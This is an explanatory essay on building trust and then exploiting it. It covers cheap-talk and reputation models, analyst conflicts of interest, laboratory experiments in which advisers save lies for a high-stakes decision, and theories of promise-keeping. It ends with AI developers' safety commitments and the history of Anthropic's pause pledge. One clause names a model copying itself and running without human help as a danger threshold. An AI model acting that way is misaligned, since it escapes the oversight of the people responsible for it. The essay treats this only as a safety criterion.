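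When biased analysts are known to lean toward "buy", a loyal analyst faces the problem Morris described, and may avoid saying "buy" because biased analysts say it so often. Meng (2015), in *Analyst Reputation, Communication, and Information Acquisition*, points out that Bénabou and Laroque avoid this problem by assuming that loyal experts always tell the truth. He looks for conditions under which that assumption would hold. In his model, analysts choose how much effort to put into research before they make two recommendations. Loyal analysts do more research because they care whether investors make good decisions, while biased analysts want investors to buy regardless.

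Accuracy then becomes evidence of loyalty. Suppose loyal analysts are right 90% of the time and biased ones 75%, and both report what they find. If investors initially think an analyst is equally likely to be either type, a right call raises his reputation to about 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.29, whichever recommendation he made. If analysts care enough about the second recommendation, both types have a reason to be truthful about the first. This reverses Morris's result for a loyal adviser who cares a great deal about the future, which was the most troubling case. But the reversal depends on investors being able to see small differences in accuracy. Meng also finds that too much concern for the future can eventually reduce loyal analysts' research and leave investors worse off.

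Barbosa reviews two groups of studies of analysts' recommendations, which give mixed evidence on whether investors are deceived. In the first group, researchers measured prices immediately after a recommendation and found that "buy" ratings from analysts at investment banks moved prices less than their "sell" ratings did, so investors seemed to be discounting the "buy" ratings. In the second, researchers followed shares for longer and found that those rated "buy" by such analysts went on to perform poorly, which suggests that investors had not discounted the ratings enough.

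People have used both findings as evidence that the analysts exaggerated. Barbosa objects that the first reading assumes investors see through the exaggeration and the second assumes they don't. He argues that if investors allowed for it correctly, shares rated "buy" should still do well on average, to reward people for the risk of holding them. They should also do better than shares rated "sell", because a rare "sell" removes more of the uncertainty. He says one earlier set of results shows this pattern when reread. The existing evidence makes it fairly clear that analysts leaned towards "buy", but not that they fooled the market as a whole for long.

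Regulators acted on the suspicion anyway. After investigations by Congress, the SEC and New York's attorney general, ten leading investment banks settled in April 2003, agreeing to separate their research from their investment banking and pay $875 million in penalties. They also paid $432.5 million for independent research, which they had to distribute along with their own, and $80 million for investor education. The separation and the penalties resemble Bénabou and Laroque's approach of weakening the motive to mislead. Paying for independent research is closer to Barbosa's remedy of a second source.

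Two studies that Barbosa cites found that the settlement reduced conflicts of interest. But recommendations from both independent analysts and those at banks became less informative afterwards. Many banks also replaced their five ratings, which ran from "strong buy" to "strong sell", with "buy", "hold" and "sell". Barbosa suspects that they feared punishment for honest mistakes and chose a scale on which it was harder to be wrong.

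## Do people fall for the strategy in experiments?

It is hard to tell from share prices whether investors trusted analysts too much, because nobody outside the banks knows what the analysts believed. In a laboratory, researchers can record every lie and measure how much it harms the listener. Ettinger and Jehiel did this with a version of Sobel's game in which one decision matters much more than the others. Disloyal advisers saved their first lie for that decision about twice as often as the equilibrium predicts, and most listeners were unprepared for it.

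### How the Paris experiment worked

The researchers ran 23 sessions in Paris between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, mostly undergraduates. In each of the ten standard sessions, eight people played disloyal advisers, ten played listeners, and two computer programs that always told the truth played loyal advisers. Each listener stayed with one randomly chosen adviser for 20 decisions. Everyone then changed partners and played again, for five rounds in all.

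For each decision, the truth was 0 or 1 with equal odds. The adviser knew which and reported either 0 or 1. The listener then chose any number from 0 to 1. Before the next report, she found out whether he had lied. She lost points according to the square of her distance from the truth, as in the restaurant example, and the adviser earned the points she lost. A perfect answer earned her 100 points on an ordinary decision and 500 on the fifth, the key decision.

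The experimenters required each human adviser to tell 9, 10 or 11 lies in his 20 reports. If he ran out of lies or truths, the software chose his remaining reports. He could still decide when to lie, which was what they wanted to study.

The experimenters told the listeners that one adviser in five was a machine, that the human advisers lied about half the time overall, and that the fifth decision counted five times as much. They did not say how the human advisers earned points, reasoning that people in ordinary life usually have to infer each other's aims from behaviour. They admit that withholding this information makes equilibrium play less likely.

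### What happened at the key decision

In the experiment, 28% of the disloyal advisers told the truth four times and then lied at the key decision, compared with about 14% predicted in equilibrium.

In 212 cases, listeners reached the key decision without having seen a lie. The adviser was a machine in 100 of these cases and a person in the other 112, and nearly all of those people then lied. Advisers with a spotless record therefore lied slightly more often than they told the truth, which cannot happen in equilibrium. A listener who knew this would have leaned slightly towards the opposite of what the adviser told her.

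The average listener chose a number that made sense only if she thought the chance of a lie was about 29%, almost the same as for the fourth report. In equilibrium, her estimate would have jumped from 8% to 35%.

Advisers who used the deceptive tactic earned an average of 361 points over the first five decisions, while those who lied earlier earned 292. The equilibrium probabilities imply that both groups should have earned about 238. Ettinger and Jehiel think the early liars earned more than predicted because listeners who had caught them kept trying to guess the truth, as children do in rock-paper-scissors, when they should have chosen 1/2 every time. The advantage of waiting to lie is unlikely to be due to chance, because it remains clear when Ettinger and Jehiel treat each of the ten sessions as a single observation.

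Listeners believed false reports about the large decision, but on the small ones they were, if anything, too wary. As long as they saw no lie, they acted as if the chance of one was 33% at the first report, 11% by the ninth and about 7% after that. It never fell below 6%, even after 18 true reports. If they had seen no lie by the sixth decision, they could have stopped doubting the reports, because almost every disloyal adviser had lied by then.

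### Trusting and cautious listeners

The average combines two main patterns. Among listeners who had seen no lie, 57% had trust in the adviser that kept rising or held steady through the key decision. Another 24% also grew more trusting over the first four reports but became cautious at the fifth. The remaining 19% followed neither pattern.

Given how advisers behaved, the cautious listeners could expect 695 of the 900 points at stake in the first five decisions, and the trusting ones 615. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence on advisers' earnings if we count each session as one observation. A listener who ignored her adviser and chose 1/2 every time would lose a quarter of the stake, so she was certain of 675 points. The trusting listeners, who were the majority, would have been better off doing this.

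### Why four true reports looked like proof

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results by supposing that three quarters of people, advisers and listeners alike, reason *coarsely*. A coarse listener knows how often disloyal advisers lie but ignores when they do. She has heard that half of their reports are false, so she thinks any report from a disloyal adviser has an even chance of being false, regardless of the stake or what he has said so far.

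Suppose an advisee thinks that 20 out of 100 advisers are loyal. She expects 40 of the 80 disloyal ones to tell the truth in their first report, 20 in their first two, 10 in their first three, and 5 in all of their first four. After four true reports, she thinks that 20 of the 25 advisers with a clean record are loyal, so her adviser's reputation has risen from 20% to 80%. She expects even a disloyal adviser to lie only half the time, so she gives the fifth report a 10% chance of being false.

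Her arithmetic is right for advisers who spread their lies evenly, but a disloyal adviser can tell ten lies in 20 reports without telling any in the first four. If all 80 disloyal advisers saved their lies in this way, all 100 advisers would have a clean record at the key decision, and her adviser's reputation would still be 20%. She would give the fifth report a 10% chance of being false, when the true figure was 80%.

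In their model, only a quarter of the disloyal advisers are sophisticated enough to build trust before they lie. The rest, called coarse, don't see that a lie today will affect how far the listener trusts them tomorrow, so they lie at random. Out of 100 advisers, 20 are loyal, 20 are sophisticated and 60 are coarse. All the loyal and sophisticated advisers get through the first four reports without a lie, and so do about 4 of the coarse ones, by luck. Half of these 44 or so advisers then give a false report at the key decision.

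A sophisticated listener works this out. She acts as trusting as everyone else on the small decisions, so that a sophisticated adviser won't realise she is sophisticated too, and then chooses 1/2 at the fifth decision, the key one. He still saves his first lie for that decision, because three in four listeners are coarse. In the model, he can expect about 371 points if he does this and no more than 236 if he lies sooner.

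### How well does this explain the results?

Some of the theory's fit is built in, because the authors set the share of sophisticated people at a quarter to get the right number of deceptive advisers, with 25% using the tactic deliberately and about 2% by luck. The same quarter also matches the share of listeners who grew cautious, 24%, which is stronger evidence for the theory.

The figure of three quarters doesn't fit all the results. If a quarter of listeners put the chance of a lie at the key decision at 50% and the rest put it at 10%, the average estimate would be 20%, but it was about 29%. A statistical method that allows for careless mistakes also classed only 58% of listeners as coarse. So the experiment supports the claim that more than half of these listeners reasoned coarsely better than it supports the figure of three quarters.

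For more direct evidence of what listeners were thinking, the experimenters ran extra sessions in which they asked listeners, before each answer was revealed, how likely their adviser was to be a machine. The trusting listeners raised their estimates about as much after a true fourth report as after a true fifth one. The cautious listeners hardly changed theirs after the fourth but raised them sharply after the fifth. They had understood that a disloyal adviser had little reason to lie at the fourth decision and a strong reason to lie at the fifth, so their caution was more than nervousness about a large stake.

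A rival theory, in which each person thinks a fixed number of steps ahead of the others, also predicts that many advisers would use the deceptive tactic. But it implies that listeners one step ahead of those advisers would believe the first four reports completely and then bet heavily against the fifth, and the experiment showed no sign of this.

Earlier experiments on reputation, such as Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, fit equilibrium theory better, though sometimes only after allowing for people's own beliefs about how many borrowers were honest. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that their game differs in that a disloyal adviser gains nothing by passing for a loyal one forever, and needs the listener's trust only until he can use it.

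### Changing the stakes and the odds

The experimenters varied the game in several ways to see whether people would respond as the equilibrium predicts. The earnings in the table cover the first five decisions.

| Version of the game | Predicted use of the deceptive tactic | Actual use | Average points from the tactic | Average points from lying earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% | 361 | 292 |
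| Key decision worth ten times the others | 18% | 19% | 675 | 403 |
| One adviser in ten a machine | 7.5% | 25% | 355 | 297 |
| Listeners told what advisers earn | 14% | 19% | 317 | 290 |
| Game ends at the key decision | 14% | 5% | 353 | 316 |

The equilibrium prediction fails most clearly in the sessions with fewer machines. When loyal advisers are rarer, a clean record should win less trust, so a disloyal adviser should have less reason to build one. Yet a quarter of the disloyal advisers still used the tactic, and it was still profitable. More than two-thirds of the clean records at the key decision must have belonged to people about to lie.

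When the key decision was worth ten times the others, the share of advisers using the tactic came close to the prediction. This is probably a coincidence, because the larger prize was predicted to make the tactic more common than in the standard game, and it became less common. The tactic was also far more profitable than lying early, so many advisers gave up points by not using it. The paper suggests that a larger stake attracts more attention. Slightly more listeners grew cautious (30%), and some advisers may have expected that.

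In further sessions without a quota of lies, people lied in 46% of their reports, and 28% of them used the deceptive tactic, the same as before. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the quota, which could have led advisers to choose the best moment for one of the ten lies they had to tell anyway.

### Learning by being deceived

In the standard sessions, listeners as a group did not improve. The share who trusted the adviser was 56% in the first two rounds and 56% in the fifth.

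Individual listeners did learn after an adviser had used the tactic on them. In the last two rounds, 48% of listeners who had met such an adviser were trusting and 30% were cautious, compared with 74% and 3% of those who hadn't. These groups were small, but listeners were matched with advisers at random, so the experience probably caused the difference.

Listeners learned faster when the experimenters told them that the human advisers gained whatever listeners lost, though knowing this made little difference at first. In the first two rounds, the tactic earned advisers about 380 points, roughly 100 more than lying earlier. From the third round on, it earned no more than lying earlier. By the last two rounds, 60% of the listeners who had already met a deceiver were cautious at the key decision and 13% were still trusting.

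Knowing the adviser's motive didn't protect people until they had seen him act on it, when it helped them understand what had happened. A listener who doesn't know what her adviser wants may think his lie at the key decision was just one of the ten he had to tell. If she knows that he profits from her mistakes, she can see why he lied at that decision.

### When nothing follows the key decision

Stopping the game after the fifth decision should make no difference in equilibrium, because every disloyal adviser will have lied by then. But only 12 of 240 advisers (5%) used the tactic in these sessions. Of the 46 who had told the truth three times, 46% lied at the fourth report, and of the 25 who had still not lied, 48% lied at the fifth. These rates are close to those of advisers choosing at random, who would produce the tactic about 3% of the time.

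Ettinger and Jehiel reported this result in both their 2016 draft and their 2021 paper. They listed it among their main findings in the draft, but in the published introduction they left it out of the lists of variants and results and described it later. They say in both versions that neither the equilibrium nor coarse reasoning explains it.

The table shows the earnings reported in the draft. The tactic's advantage of 37 points is small enough to be chance, but the few advisers who tried it at least don't seem to have earned less. The authors suggest that advisers may be less likely to expect naive listeners when the key decision is also the last. They also note that a shorter game is simpler, which may change how people think about it.

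The missing quota can't be the reason for the drop, since the tactic was just as common without a quota in the longer game. Until someone explains the drop, the 28% figure is a poor guide to what people do when the relationship ends with the key decision.

### Advisers who hold back to stay credible

Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied advisers whose interests only partly conflict with their listeners'. They recruited 690 people at Florida State University and put them in groups of five investors and one adviser. Each investor could keep 7 points or invest them. Each person who invested received points equal to the number of people who invested plus the quality of the project, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. For example, if all five invested in a project of quality 4, each received 9 points.

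The adviser saw an estimate of the project's quality that was right 80% of the time, then told the group whether to invest. He earned 10 points if everyone invested in a project with a quality above 0, or if nobody invested in one with a quality of 0. Otherwise he earned 2. He therefore wanted everyone to invest even at a quality of 1, when each investor would get back only 6 of her 7 points.

The groups played ten rounds without advice and 20 with it. In the rounds with advice, only 14% of advisers consistently recommended every project that would benefit them. Another 29% did not recommend projects with an estimate of 1, and 24% also withheld their recommendation from better projects. The rest followed no consistent rule. In groups that had rarely invested before, advisers who withheld their recommendation only from the worst projects earned the most.

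Those advisers had chosen their own rule, so they may have done well for reasons other than the rule. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran sessions in which a computer recommended every project that suited the adviser. Investors followed the computer's advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers. After adjusting for differences in luck, the researchers found that the adviser earned no more than usual.

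After an adviser gave bad advice by recommending a project of quality 0 or 1, fewer investors followed his next two recommendations to invest, though the effect had faded by the third. Advisers then moved to new groups, who could see their records. When an adviser who had never given bad advice recommended investing, an average of 4.08 of the five new investors did so, compared with 2.92 for an adviser who had given bad advice at least twice. Some of that bad advice came from wrong estimates, and the researchers found that advisers who were merely unlucky also lost trust.

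When estimates were more accurate (right 90% of the time), investors followed advice more often, and both investors and advisers earned more. The increase was larger than fewer mistakes alone could explain. Letting investors see afterwards what the adviser had known made no clear difference to earnings.

This experiment shows that many people will give up small gains to be believed later, which seems at odds with the idea that three in four advisers don't see how a lie today affects trust tomorrow. The Florida advisers may have seen the connection more easily because they could watch investors stop following them. The experiment does not test the deceptive tactic, because it has no hidden enemy and no single large stake.

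The advisers' influence also came partly from coordination. Investing paid only if others invested too, so an investor might follow the adviser because she expected the rest of the group to. When the researchers showed everyone the adviser's estimate beforehand, investors followed his advice to invest just as often.

### How far do the results apply outside the laboratory?

Participants in both experiments played for small sums. On average, they earned €15.45 in Paris and $23.57 in Florida, where the total included $10 for turning up. A listener with more to lose might think harder, as the slight rise in caution when the key decision was worth ten times the others suggests. But her adviser might also think harder about how to deceive her.

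The Paris experimenters assigned the disloyal role and paid people to play it. The 28% is therefore the share of disloyal advisers who thought of waiting, or happened to wait, and doesn't measure how many real advisers are disloyal. The game also removed most of the reasons a person might feel bad about lying to someone who trusted him.

The instructions may have encouraged coarse reasoning. They gave listeners the overall rate of lying but not when the lies occurred, so assuming a constant rate was easiest. Ettinger and Jehiel argue that people are often in this position outside the laboratory, where they may know roughly how honest a group is but not when its members lie.

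In other ways the listeners' task was easy. They knew how many advisers were loyal and which decision mattered most, and they found out at once whether each report was true. The loyal advisers never made honest mistakes, so a single false report proved that an adviser was disloyal. Listeners outside the laboratory may have none of these advantages.

A guest planning her only daughter's wedding may also have less chance to learn. In Paris, a listener who met a deceiver in the first round had four more rounds in which to use the lesson. The paper also points out that newcomers keep replacing experienced people, so deception can continue to work even if everyone eventually learns to recognise it.

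## Does the theory carry over from advice to promises?

Each report the advisers in Paris made was already true or false when the listener heard it. A promise is not yet true or false, because the person who makes it decides later whether to keep it. When the waiter says that the fish is good tonight, nothing he does afterwards can change whether that was true. But if the restaurant's owner tells the guest that he will hire six extra cooks for the wedding, he may not mean it, or he may mean it and then change his mind when he sees the cost or find that no cooks are available.

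By Sobel's definition, only the owner who never meant to keep the promise lied. In all three cases, the guest sees that the cooks are missing from the wedding.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, point out another difference. There is only one true report of the fish, but there are many promises an owner could make and keep, so he can have a perfect record by promising very little. In their model, a true report never lowers a person's reputation, but a kept promise can if dishonest people make that kind of promise more often than honest people do.

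### A reputation for keeping one's word

Their model replaces loyalty with honesty. An honest owner need not share the guest's aims. He chooses his promises to suit himself but keeps them whenever he can. An opportunistic owner promises and does whatever he likes. Each guest comes once, hears that day's promise, and knows whether the owner kept his earlier ones.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives payoffs that show what such a reputation is worth. On a normal day when customers come, the owner earns 1 if he works hard and 2 if he cuts corners. On a difficult day, hard work loses him 1 even if customers come. A customer gains 2 from a good dinner and loses 2 from a bad one, so she comes if a good dinner is more likely than a bad one.

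Suppose four days in five are normal. An owner known for always working hard has to do so on difficult days too, and averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An owner known for keeping his word can promise hard work on normal days and tell customers not to expect it on difficult ones. Customers stay at home on the difficult days and he earns nothing, so his average is 0.8.

The main result is that a very patient owner of either type can count on nearly 0.8 in every equilibrium. Each day, he only has to make the promise he would most like customers to believe, and keep it.

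This requires customers to think that the owner sometimes has no choice about whether to work hard. Suppose he always has a choice, and customers believe that only opportunists promise hard work. An honest owner who promised it would get no customers, so he never does, and nothing contradicts their belief. But if an inspector sometimes visits and makes cutting corners impossible, even an honest owner will promise hard work on those days, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of opportunism.

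The proof counts the promises that customers seriously doubt. Say one owner in ten is honest, and both types make the same promises equally often. If a customer gives a promise no more than an even chance and the owner keeps it, his reputation for honesty at least doubles. It can go from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, but it can't double again. An owner who always keeps his word can therefore face this much doubt at most three times. In general,

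number of days with a doubted promise ≤ ln(1/r) / ln(1/k),

where r is his starting reputation and k is the highest chance, on such a day, that he keeps whatever promise he makes.

With r at 0.1 and k at 0.5, the limit is 3.3. It is much higher if the doubted promise is rare, because customers learn little from seeing the owner keep promises that nobody doubted. If he makes the doubted promise on only one day in 100 and is certain to keep his word on the other 99, k is 0.995 and the limit is about 460 days.

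This limits the number of occasions on which an opportunist with a clean record can be likely to break his word, because keeping it on enough of those occasions would convince everyone that he was honest. It doesn't limit what he does after his first broken promise, or how often he breaks promises that customers had good reason to believe. The payoff result guarantees the owner's earnings, but it doesn't guarantee that customers get the dinner they were promised.

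Letting customers see more doesn't always help the owner. In one example, Fudenberg and colleagues let customers look up every past promise and action, instead of only whether the two matched. An opportunist can count on a payoff of about 1.95 with the shorter record, but the full record allows an equilibrium in which he gets 1.75. To look honest, he then has to keep his promises and also make the same ones an honest owner would, which may not suit him.

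### When a promise proves impossible to keep

In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers. By the end of the year, losses at recently bought foreign businesses had wiped out the surplus, which made it hard to pay high bonuses. Fudenberg and colleagues use the case to show that a company can break a promise it had intended to keep. They also mention the investment bank First Boston, where many senior people left for a rival in the early 1990s after receiving smaller bonuses than the bank had promised.

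An outsider who can't tell whether an owner could have kept a promise has to treat a broken one as investors treat a wrong forecast. Suppose honest owners have to break 5% of their promises and opportunists break half of theirs. One broken promise lowers an owner's reputation from 0.8 to about 0.29, and he needs to keep the next four to bring it back above 0.8.

An owner can also lose reputation while behaving as honestly as possible. Suppose most honest owners make modest promises and have to break 1 in 100, while opportunists break 2 in 100. An owner who makes more ambitious promises, and keeps them whenever he can, might also break 2 in 100. His record will then look like an opportunist's, and customers will eventually doubt him.

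The doubt is temporary because customers who doubt a promise must think that an opportunist would probably break it, so keeping it is strong evidence of honesty. For example, suppose opportunists break half of the doubted promises, and the owner behaves like a typical honest one until customers trust him again. By the method in the proof, customers then doubt no more than about 6 in every 1,000 promises in the long run. Doubt can return any number of times, but the share of promises it affects shrinks towards zero as owners get better at predicting what they will be able to do.

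The result therefore depends on people rarely misjudging what they can deliver. That assumption is reasonable for a promise about tomorrow's dinner, but less so for one about unfamiliar circumstances years away. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that what is possible on one day is unrelated to what was possible the day before, and they don't know whether the result holds without that assumption.

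### Promises that depend on circumstances

Many important promises apply only if something happens. Suppose a restaurant owner promises to close whenever the cold store fails. Customers can see whether he closes, but not whether the cold store has failed.

*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies this problem. Its main example is a country that wants others to know it will fight if, and only if, it detects an attack. Observers see when it fights but not what it detected. If it has fought half the time, they might conclude that it fights at random, in which case they gain nothing by keeping the peace and may as well attack.

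Their condition for building the right reputation is that whoever makes the promise must lose less by taking the promised action, rather than the alternative, in the circumstances the promise covers than in others. Suppose the country loses 0.4 by fighting after an attack and 0.7 by fighting in peacetime. If it is going to fight a certain number of times, it would rather do so after attacks. Observers can work this out, so its record of fighting is believable evidence that it responds to attacks. This kind of strategy is called *monotone* because the action moves in step with the circumstances.

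Now suppose that fighting lowers the country's payoff by 0.8 after an attack but by only 0.5 in peacetime. The country would rather build its record by fighting when nobody has attacked, and observers know it. If it detects attacks correctly 95% of the time, it can secure a payoff of 0.95 in the first case but gets only about 0.81 in the second, unless observers started with a substantial belief that it was committed to the right rule. The 0.81 is what it would get if everyone attacked and it never fought back.

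The owner's promise could fall on either side of this line. Closing normally costs him a day's takings. It costs him less if the cold store has failed, because serving spoiled fish could make his customers ill. But cold stores may fail mostly in heatwaves, when the restaurant is full, so closing might cost him most on the days he promised to do it. He would then be tempted to close on a quiet day, call it a precaution, and stay open when the cold store fails in a heatwave.

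The condition in a promise may also never have been met. Suppose half of all owners would close after a failure and half never would, and this restaurant has been open for 100 days without a break. If the guest knows that the cold store has worked throughout, she learns nothing from those 100 days about what he would do if it failed, and his reputation stays at 0.5. If she doesn't know, his reputation falls to 0.38, because with a 1-in-200 chance of failure each day, an honest owner would stay open for all 100 days only 61% of the time, while an owner who never closes would do so every time. An AI developer's pledge to pause has the same conditional form.

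Luo and Wolitzky avoid this difficulty by assuming that every circumstance has some chance of arising in every round, so a patient player faces the test repeatedly. Observers must also be able to distinguish him from someone who follows a different fixed rule, such as closing at random equally often, or at least believe that such people are much rarer.

Pure advice doesn't meet their condition, because saying "fish" requires no sacrifice from the waiter whether the fish is good or bad. A small disadvantage to lying is enough to change this. They describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, but finds it slightly harder to recommend convicting an innocent person than a guilty one. If he is patient, he can do nearly as well as if he had committed to a rule in advance, even if nobody ever learns which defendants were guilty. In one respect, then, promises of action are easier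 to believe than advice, because acting usually requires some sacrifice, and how much often depends on the circumstances.

### If nobody is certain to keep his word

Both models include someone who follows his rule even when breaking it would pay. There is no such person among Pei's sellers, who are all tempted to save themselves the cost of good work. If they are very patient, the most a seller can average is

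(1 − g × own cost) × (1 − lowest cost) / (1 − g × lowest cost),

where g is the chance of good work that buyers require, and the lowest cost is that of the most reliable kind of seller buyers think possible.

Suppose g is 0.8 and a seller's cost could be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The middle seller can average about 0.65, compared with 0.60 if buyers knew his cost. In any equilibrium close to the best one for sellers, buyers trust him and he does good work in about 76% of rounds, they trust him and he does bad work in 19%, and they don't trust him in the other 5%. With possible costs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, those shares would be about 67%, 17% and 17%.

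Broken promises therefore continue as the record grows. The middle seller keeps betraying about one in five of the buyers who trust him, which is the most they will tolerate. The most reliable seller gains nothing from buyers' uncertainty, because he has no better seller to imitate. Pei also can't rule out equilibria in which buyers never trust anyone, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient owner does well in every equilibrium.

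How much this matters depends on whether some people are nearly immune to temptation. As the lowest cost approaches zero, every seller's highest average payoff approaches what he could get by binding himself in advance. *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) shows that in a game with a fixed number of rounds, uncertainty about people's payoffs can have the same effect as assuming that some of them are bound to a plan. The guest only has to believe that some owners might have unusual reasons to keep their word, not that they are incapable of breaking it. Pei allows less variety, since his sellers must all know their own payoffs and rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Someone judging a real promise would have to ask whether the person making it could have such reasons.

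### One promise worth a hundred ordinary ones

The guarantees for patient players hold for given stakes, provided the player is patient enough for those stakes. Suppose every day is normal, so that an owner whom customers trust earns 1 by working hard and 2 by cutting corners. He values each day 1% less than the day before, so all his future days of being trusted are worth 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 99. He would gain 1 and lose 99 by breaking an ordinary promise, so even an opportunist keeps it.

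Now the guest books her daughter's wedding, which is worth 100 ordinary days. If the owner keeps his promise, he earns 100 and still has future trust worth 99, for a total of 199. If he breaks it, he earns 200. An opportunist breaks it, for the same reason that a disloyal adviser lies when today's gain exceeds the value of later influence.

Suppose 60% of owners are honest and this one has kept 1,000 ordinary promises. Opportunists would have kept them all too, so his reputation is still 0.6. His promise about the wedding has a 60% chance of being good, which is enough for the guest to accept it, and a 40% chance of ending in a ruined wedding. Even if he breaks it, the promise doesn't count as doubted in the proof by Fudenberg and colleagues, because she was right to rely on it given what she knew. The betrayal therefore doesn't affect their bound.

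A direct limit on the number of betrayals would not protect her either. If an owner could break only one promise in 1,000, and all the promises mattered equally, at most 0.1% of his customers' total stakes would be at risk. But if one promise is worth 100 and the other 999 are worth 1 each, breaking only the large one affects 100 out of 1,099, or about 9% of the total. Luo and Wolitzky's proof also limits the number of rounds without accounting for how much each one matters. If observers initially believe there is a 1% chance that a player is committed to the right rule, the proof allows up to about 920 rounds in which their forecast of what he will do is wrong by more than ten percentage points, and any of those could be the important one.

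Long-run averages are particularly unhelpful to the guest because each customer in these models appears only once. She is planning one wedding, so she can't average good and bad days as the owner can.

A more patient owner would keep his promise for this wedding but could still break one with more at stake. If he valued each day only 0.1% less than the day before, his future trust would be worth 999, so he would keep a promise worth 100 but break one worth 1,000. Fudenberg and colleagues say in the earlier version that their result can allow for circumstances that change over time, provided that payoffs stay within a fixed limit. A wedding worth 100 is within such a limit, so the theorem still holds for a sufficiently patient owner, but how patient he must be depends on the largest stake he could ever face.

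A promiser with a believable excuse needs less temptation to break his word. Suppose the owner in the first example can claim that the extra cooks never arrived, and there is an even chance that future customers will believe him and trust him as before. He then loses 49.5 on average by breaking his word, so a promise worth 50 ordinary ones is enough to make him break it.

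## What have AI developers promised and done about pausing?

Outsiders know most about the safety promises that AI developers can keep with little sacrifice. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and nine more companies signed over the next year. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

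In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on the evidence of compliance each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

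A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done what it promised. Companies have good reason to keep security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A high score is also limited evidence because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and public information rarely shows whether a company changed its conduct because of them.

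Developers have also published safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of seeing its own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish such frameworks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level called for stronger protection against theft and misuse.

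The pause pledge followed from this scheme. Using the words "we commit to pause", Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to put off releasing new ones, if its ability to build more capable models ran ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test indicated danger before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, it would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

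Anthropic wrote in a footnote to this version of the policy that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions after consulting governments. Its board could also amend the policy, as long as the company published the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small.

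The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists earlier revisions. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full tests to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before it had models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring level-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and that same month it began applying level-3 safeguards to its models.

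Anthropic kept the pledge through these changes. Its May 2025 policy said that if one model needed level-3 security that was not ready, and another model still in training proved as capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, and Anthropic expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely.

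### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated the safeguards Anthropic planned to adopt whatever its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic retained two promises to delay. Both covered only "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would delay until its own containment matched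 theirs. It made no promise to delay if a careless competitor was ahead or close behind.

Anthropic softened this slightly in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the July version says it "would strongly consider pausing". The company called most of the April changes clarifications. In July it also revised the definition of a highly capable model, which both promises to delay depend on. A model would not qualify if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

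### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said that its tests had given less definite answers than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The company had adopted the safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases, but uncertain results did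 little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

The highest levels might also have required safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It chose instead to rewrite the policy before reaching those levels.

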